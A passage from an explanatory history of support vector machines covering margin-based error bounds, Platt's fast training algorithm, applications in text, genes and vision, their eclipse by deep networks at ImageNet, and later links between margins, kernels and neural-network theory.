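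But he found two gaps in the argument. The first is that the error bound applies to a family of classifiers chosen before anyone sees the data, but the margin is known only after training. Burges called the original argument flawed for this reason and cited Vapnik's 1995 book on the point. The second is that the formula holds for classifiers that leave new examples inside the margin unlabelled and never count them as errors, but an SVM has to label them.

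Without a limit on the margin, the family consists of every SVM that training could produce with a given kernel. Burges proved that the VC dimension of this family is one more than the number of dimensions of the feature space. For a Gaussian kernel, the VC dimension is infinite, because a narrow enough Gaussian makes training examples almost independent of each other, so the SVM can fit any labels on any number of them. When the VC dimension is infinite, the error bound guarantees nothing. In 1998 Burges concluded that no theory guaranteed that a given family of SVMs would be highly accurate on a given problem.

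He still thought the margin mattered. An infinite VC dimension does not imply poor results, since the rule that copies the label of the nearest training example also has one and often works well. He also cited a theorem of Vapnik's that, for hyperplanes through the origin, the average error is at most the average of R²/γ² divided by the number of examples. These averages are over possible training sets, so the result on any particular one can still be bad.

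### Bounds that use the observed margin

John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony closed the first gap in *Structural Risk Minimization over Data-Dependent Hierarchies* (1998). They counted only labellings that a hyperplane can produce with a margin of at least γ at every point. They then proved the guarantee for many margin values at once, dividing the allowed probability of failure among them, so it remains valid when the margin is measured after training. Herbrich, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, in *Sparsity vs. Large Margins for Linear Classifiers*, give a slightly improved version. With probability 1 − η, a hyperplane that separates ℓ training examples with margin γ satisfies

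probability of error ≤ (2/ℓ)[k log₂(8eℓ/k) log₂(32ℓ) + log₂(8ℓ/η)],

where k is 64R²/γ², rounded up. The number of features does not appear, so the bound is valid even for a Gaussian kernel.

This answers the objection about infinite VC dimension, but it doesn't explain an error rate of 1.1 percent. The margin cannot exceed R, and even at γ = R the formula gives about 64 percent for 60,000 examples. Herbrich and colleagues calculated that lowering this figure to 29 percent would take 153,892 examples. Burges knew an earlier version of this approach from *A Framework for Structural Risk Minimisation* (Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues, 1996), and he had objected that its bounds were much looser than even the VC bounds.

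The 1998 bound also required perfect separation, so it did not cover the soft margin. *Further Results on the Margin Distribution* (Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini, 1999) extended it by giving each training example an extra dimension. The coordinate in that dimension can make up any shortfall from the margin, so the data become separable in the larger space. New examples have no component in the extra dimensions, so their predictions do not change. The capacity term then depends roughly on (R + D)²/γ², where D² is the sum of the squared shortfalls, so a few examples that fall short of the margin loosen the bound but do not invalidate it.

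Another option in the 1995 appendix is to minimize the sum of squared slacks, which is equivalent to running the hard-margin method after adding a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini also derived a bound for linear slack. Their work gave a theoretical reason for these penalties, which Cortes and Vapnik had proposed as heuristics.

In 2000, Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson raised a different doubt in *From Margin To Sparsity*. They studied the perceptron rule, which stops at any boundary that separates the classes. If a boundary with a wide margin exists, the perceptron makes few corrections before it stops, so its solution depends on few examples. They used this to derive an error bound for the perceptron that depends on the margin an SVM would have achieved on the same data, and it was better than the bounds then available for the SVM itself. This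 suggests that part of the SVM's success comes from data and kernels that allow a wide margin, whether or not the algorithm searches for one. Finding the widest margin can still help, as it did for the linear classifiers of 1992.

Later work made the bounds much tighter. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* eliminated a squared logarithm and cut the constant from about 1,000 to 9 or 18. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund and colleagues, 2020) gave nearly matching upper and lower bounds. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) closed the remaining gap for both hard and soft margins, apart from constant factors. The 2025 bound adds the share of training examples with a margin below γ to a term that shrinks as γ and the number of examples grow, which is close to the trade-off that C controls.

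The lower limits mean that, for some distributions of data, a hyperplane with a wide margin performs about as badly as the bound allows. A much better guarantee for digits must therefore use something besides the margin and the number of examples, such as how the digits are distributed or which hyperplane the algorithm picks.

Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, used the choice of hyperplane. Their theorem covers only the hard-margin solution, for hyperplanes through the origin, and has no logarithm of the number of examples. With probability 1 − η, the error is at most

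648(R²/γ² + ln(1/η))/ℓ,

with R and γ both measured on the training data. For 60,000 examples, 95 percent confidence and the widest possible margin, this gives about 4.3 percent, where the 1998 formula gave 64. If the margin is only a tenth of the radius, the result is above 100 percent and the theorem again guarantees nothing.

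## How support vector machines came to lead machine learning and lost the lead

In 1998 only a small group of researchers used support vector machines. John Platt of Microsoft Research suggested that this was because training was slow on large problems and the training programs were difficult to write. Over the next few years, better software removed both obstacles.

### Faster training and free software

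The dual problem uses a table of kernel values with an entry for every pair of training examples. A computer with 128 megabytes of memory could hold the table for about 4,000 examples, but the 60,000 digits of MNIST need 3.6 billion entries. Chunking, the Bell Labs method of adding the data in pieces, reduced the table to roughly the entries for the support vectors. Even that table could be too large for memory, and each step needed a numerical optimization package.

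Platt (1998), in *Sequential Minimal Optimization*, proposed changing only two weights at a time. Two is the smallest possible number, because Σ αᵢyᵢ must stay at zero and a change in one weight has to be balanced by another. With the other weights fixed, the objective is a parabola along a line, and a formula gives its best point:

new α₂ = α₂ + y₂(E₁ − E₂) / (K₁₁ + K₂₂ − 2K₁₂).

Here E is an example's current output minus its label, and the denominator is the squared distance between the two examples in feature space. If the formula would take either weight below 0 or above C, the program stops at the limit. It then adjusts α₁ to restore the balance and moves on to another pair.

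The XOR problem takes two steps. With all weights at zero, the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) have errors of −1 and +1, and the denominator is 9 + 9 − 2 = 16. Both weights move to their final value of 1/8. The same step on the other two corners completes the solution.

*Using Analytic QP and Sparseness to Speed Training of Support Vector Machines* compared the training times of Platt's method and chunking. On 11,221 examples of census data, training a linear SVM to predict whether a household earned more than $50,000 took 13.7 seconds with his method and 20,711 seconds, or nearly six hours, with chunking. This was his most favourable case. On MNIST his method was only 1.7 times as fast as chunking. But its advantage on the census task grew with the data. Doubling the number of examples multiplied the training time by about 3.5 for his method and 8.6 for chunking.

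Free programs spread the method further by letting people try an SVM without writing any optimization code. Thorsten Joachims at the University of Dortmund wrote SVMlight, which was free for scientific use and adjusted ten weights at a time by default. It was slower than Platt's program on the linear census task but faster with a Gaussian kernel, taking 285 seconds where Platt's took 442. Chih-Chung Chang and Chih-Jen Lin in Taiwan released LIBSVM in 2000, and the machine learning toolkit Weka included a version of Platt's algorithm.

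### Text, genes and pedestrians

Sorting documents by topic was an early success for SVMs. A common representation has one feature for each distinct word, which gives more than 10,000 features. Researchers usually discarded most of them to prevent overfitting. In *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, Joachims showed that discarding words loses information. He ranked the words by how informative they were about a topic, and a simple classifier that used only the lowest-ranked words still did much better than chance. He argued that an SVM could keep all the words because its wide margin protects it from overfitting.

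Joachims tested this on medical abstracts in 23 disease categories, using 10,000 abstracts for training and 10,000 for testing. He measured precision, the share of documents assigned to a category that belong in it, and recall, the share of documents belonging in a category that the classifier finds. At the setting where precision and recall are equal, the SVM scored 66.0 percent and the best of four older methods scored 59.1 percent. The SVM scored highest in all 23 categories.

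Speed and simplicity were as much a part of the SVM's appeal as accuracy. In *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization*, Dumais, Platt and colleagues (1998) used Platt's algorithm to train SVMs on Reuters news stories. On the ten largest categories, a linear SVM scored 92.0 percent, decision trees 88.4 and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, 81.5. The comparison with naive Bayes was uneven, since the SVM used 300 words per category and naive Bayes only 50. The SVM trained in less than two seconds per category, compared with about 70 for a decision tree. Dumais and colleagues also noted that another group had scored 87.8 percent on the Reuters collection by combining 100 decision trees, slightly above the SVM's 87.0 for all categories.

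In the same year, Schölkopf wrote in *SVMs* that the field probably still lacked an application where SVMs significantly outperformed every other method. Gene-expression data looked like a good candidate. A DNA microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, but a typical study had only a few dozen patients. In *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) used a linear SVM to find small sets of informative genes. They trained it on all the genes, removed the gene with the smallest squared weight, and repeated both steps on the remaining genes. Ranking genes one at a time tends to pick several that carry the same information, whereas this procedure scores each gene in combination with the others.

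On leukemia data, two genes were enough for zero leave-one-out errors, while the older ranking method needed 64 genes to get down to one error. On colon cancer data, four genes gave 98 percent accuracy, compared with 86 percent for the older method. Such figures can be too optimistic, because a patient left out of training is not a fair test if that patient's data already helped determine which genes to keep. *Evaluation of gene importance in microarray data based upon probability of selection* cites a later study that found a nonzero unbiased error on the leukemia data with few genes. The procedure still became one of the leading methods of gene selection, according to Niijima and Kuhara (2006) in *Recursive gene selection based on maximum margin criterion*, though they added that noise and outliers easily affect it because the weights depend only on the samples at the margin.

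In computer vision, *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) used a linear SVM to find pedestrians. The program divides a window of 64 by 128 pixels into small cells, records the edge directions in each cell, and adjusts for local contrast. The SVM then classifies the window using the resulting 3,780 numbers. The detector separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing test collection, so Dalal and Triggs made a harder one with more than 1,800 images of people. There it missed about 10 percent of people, with one false alarm per 10,000 windows. At equal detection rates, it produced less than a tenth as many false alarms as the best detectors based on wavelets, an earlier kind of image feature. A Gaussian kernel improved detection by about three percentage points but made the program much slower.

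The kernel, the main new idea in the 1992 paper, contributed little to these successes. Dumais, Guyon and Dalal all chose linear SVMs, and Joachims found that curved boundaries brought only small benefits in text. They applied the soft margin from the 1995 paper to features that people had designed: word counts, gene measurements and edge directions.

### How far ahead were they?

In *And the award goes to*, a post from Google's research division, Pereira (2009) called the SVM the "method of choice" for applications from image analysis to bioinformatics. Broad comparisons of methods show a smaller lead than that suggests, or none.

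*An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) tested ten methods on eleven two-class problems, using eight measures of performance. Boosted decision trees, which are built in sequence, each to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones, came first overall. Random forests, which average many randomized trees, were a close second. SVMs ranked below these and another tree-based method, roughly level with neural networks. However, the problems had at most 200 features and the study used only 5,000 training examples for each, so it did not test SVMs on the kind of data on which they had become known for performing well.

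Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina (2008), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions*, compared ten methods on eleven problems that had between 761 and 685,569 features. They divided each method's score by the median score of all ten on the same problem. Random forests averaged 1.010, neural networks 1.004, and boosted trees and SVMs 1.003. The SVM was the most accurate method for sorting newsgroup posts, with about 97.5 percent correct against a median of 96.0. SVMs led on some text problems and were competitive almost everywhere, but they dominated researchers' attention more than they dominated test scores. Neural networks, which many researchers had given up by then, did at least as well on average.

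### Two bets and the eclipse of neural networks

In March 1995 Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik made two bets, each for a fancy dinner, with LeCun as a witness. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big neural networks worked well on large datasets, with clear conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they would not, with a clause that he would still win if he found the theory himself. Vapnik then bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks like those of 1995, and Jackel bet against him.

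Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of backpropagation, later judged that both men were wrong. Each lost the bet he had proposed, because there was no such theory in 2000 and people were still using the networks in 2005. Hinton argued that the networks had been held back by computers that were too slow and datasets that were too small, rather than by a missing theory or a hopeless method.

The usual explanation at the time was that SVMs were better. They needed less expertise, gave the same result on every run and had a more satisfying theory, while most networks with several hidden layers produced unimpressive results. Hinton accepts these observations but traces the networks' failure to practical causes. He estimates that computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. People also started training with weights that were too small, so the error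 signal faded before it reached the early layers.

LeCun puts more of the blame on researchers. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied to a 2017 conference talk that compared machine learning to alchemy. He wrote that the talk's attitude had led the field to abandon neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. Training a neural network is not guaranteed to reach the best solution, so people turned to methods that had this guarantee. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light. In 2026 he told Mitchell that neural networks had become a "topic of mockery" even though they performed well.

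LeCun and Hinton disagree partly because they mean different networks. LeCun's evidence comes mainly from convolutional networks, which Hinton treats as an exception to the general failure. The benchmarks support LeCun's claim that networks were not inaccurate enough to justify abandoning them, since LeNet5 beat the SVM on MNIST and networks were still competitive in 2008, but they do not show that networks were better in general. Hinton's explanation better accounts for the timing of the revival, which came when large labelled datasets and fast graphics processors were available.

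The breakup of AT&T in 1996 also interrupted the work on neural networks. The engineers who built the cheque readers went to Lucent, the researchers stayed with AT&T, and the patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, where, LeCun said, nobody knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun turned to compressing scanned documents and returned to neural networks in 2002. He, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later adopted the name "deep learning", partly to escape the bad reputation of the name "neural networks". When the NIPS conference rejected their proposed workshop in 2007, they held it anyway, and hundreds of people came.

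### Learned features and the cost of kernels

An SVM has one layer of adjustable weights. A person chooses the kernel, which determines the features, before training begins, and training sets only the weights that combine them. A multilayer network also learns the features. This made little difference for digits, because comparing pixels already works well. Comparing pixels works less well for photographs, because a dog can appear in any position, size or light, and two pictures of dogs may have almost no pixel values in common.

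Kernels also took much more time and memory as datasets grew. The ImageNet competition for recognizing objects in photographs had about 1.2 million training images, 20 times as many as MNIST. A full table of kernel values would have 1.44 trillion entries, 400 times as many as for MNIST. Platt's algorithm avoids storing the table, but its training time often grew with about the square of the number of examples. In 2008, standard programs for kernel SVMs could not handle some of the datasets used by Caruana and colleagues, who had to use an approximate method and limit it to 30 minutes per setting. Competitors at ImageNet used linear SVMs, which are much faster to train, and put their effort into designing features.

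The competition allowed five guesses per image from 1,000 categories and counted an error if all five were wrong.

| Year | Winning team | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois | Linear SVMs on hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Linear SVMs on hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | Convolutional network | 15.3% |

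Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built the network that won in 2012. It had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics processors. The winning error rate of 15.3 percent came from combining several networks, some of them trained on additional images. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2 percent. A single network tested on the 2010 images had an error rate of 17.0 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for that year's winner, so the improvement did not depend on the extra data.

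Computer vision changed quickly after this. LeCun recalled that all three reviewers rejected a paper he submitted to a conference in 2011 on labelling every pixel of an image, although his network matched the best results and was 50 times faster than its closest rival. One reviewer asked why anyone would learn features that could be designed by hand. By 2014, he said, the same conference accepted hardly any papers that did not use a neural network.

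Results in object detection show that the features mattered more than the classifier. The strongest detectors built on the edge features of Dalal and Triggs had an average precision of about 34 percent on a standard benchmark. In 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues trained linear SVMs on features from a convolutional network instead and reached 54 percent. The network's output layer reached 51 percent, though it had been trained on differently chosen examples. A year later, Girshick found that the output layer did slightly better than SVMs in a faster version of the system, so the SVMs were no longer needed.

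### Present use and theoretical legacy

SVMs are still commonly used for small and medium-sized datasets. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, provides kernel SVMs through LIBSVM, though according to its documentation, training may be impractical beyond tens of thousands of examples. In 2020 the BBVA Foundation listed genomics, cancer research, neurology and diagnostic imaging among the fields that used SVMs. Measurements in these fields often come from few patients. A linear SVM is also quick to train and gives each measurement a weight that people can inspect.

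Even on small datasets, SVMs now have strong competition. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, which makes predictions for a new table without updating its weights. On datasets of up to 10,000 examples, it outperformed SVMs, boosted trees and the other methods in their comparison.

Researchers have also used the margin to explain why neural networks generalize. In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues studied a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. They used the logistic loss, which falls towards zero as examples move further onto the correct side but never reaches it. If the classes are separable, the weight vector w therefore keeps growing. The loss of an example shrinks roughly like exp(−yᵢw·xᵢ),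 so the examples nearest the boundary soon account for almost all of the remaining loss and determine the direction of further changes. The direction of w tends to that of the hard-margin SVM, even though the training does not explicitly maximize the margin. Convergence is very slow, because the gap between the two directions shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, and halving it takes roughly t² steps in total. For deep networks the results are weaker and need more assumptions.

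Researchers returned to kernels through the study of very wide neural networks. In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that the wider a network's layers are, the less each weight needs to change during training. In the limit of infinite width, with a suitable scaling of the weights, the network behaves like a kernel machine. Its features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training, and the dot product of these features for two inputs is called the neural tangent kernel. With squared error, training amounts to kernel regression, which, unlike a support vector machine, does not maximize a margin.

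Because this kernel stays fixed, a network in this limit lacks the main advantage networks had over SVMs, the ability to learn features. In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues tested the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It classified 77 percent of the images correctly, about six percentage points below the corresponding ordinary network. The theory therefore explains only part of how networks classify images.

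Kernel machines can learn features too. In 2024 Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues described the recursive feature machine. It fits an ordinary kernel machine, measures which changes in the input affect the predictions most, stretches the input space in those directions, and repeats the process. The procedure resembles Guyon's gene selection, except that it reweights inputs instead of deleting them. A 2025 version, xRFM, splits large datasets into smaller groups to limit the computation the kernel requires. Its developers reported that it had the best overall results of 32 methods on 100 tables where the task was to predict a number.

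### Who received the credit

The Association for Computing Machinery gave its 2008 Paris Kanellakis Theory and Practice Award to Cortes and Vapnik for the soft margin. Pereira wrote that this improvement made support vector machines "really practical".

In February 2020, the BBVA Foundation announced its award to Guyon, Schölkopf and Vapnik. It credited Vapnik and Guyon with inventing the SVM and Schölkopf with extending it through kernel methods, although the 1992 paper already used kernels. The foundation did not name Cortes or Boser in the announcement. In her acceptance speech, Guyon credited Boser with the first implementation and listed Cortes among colleagues from Jackel's group.
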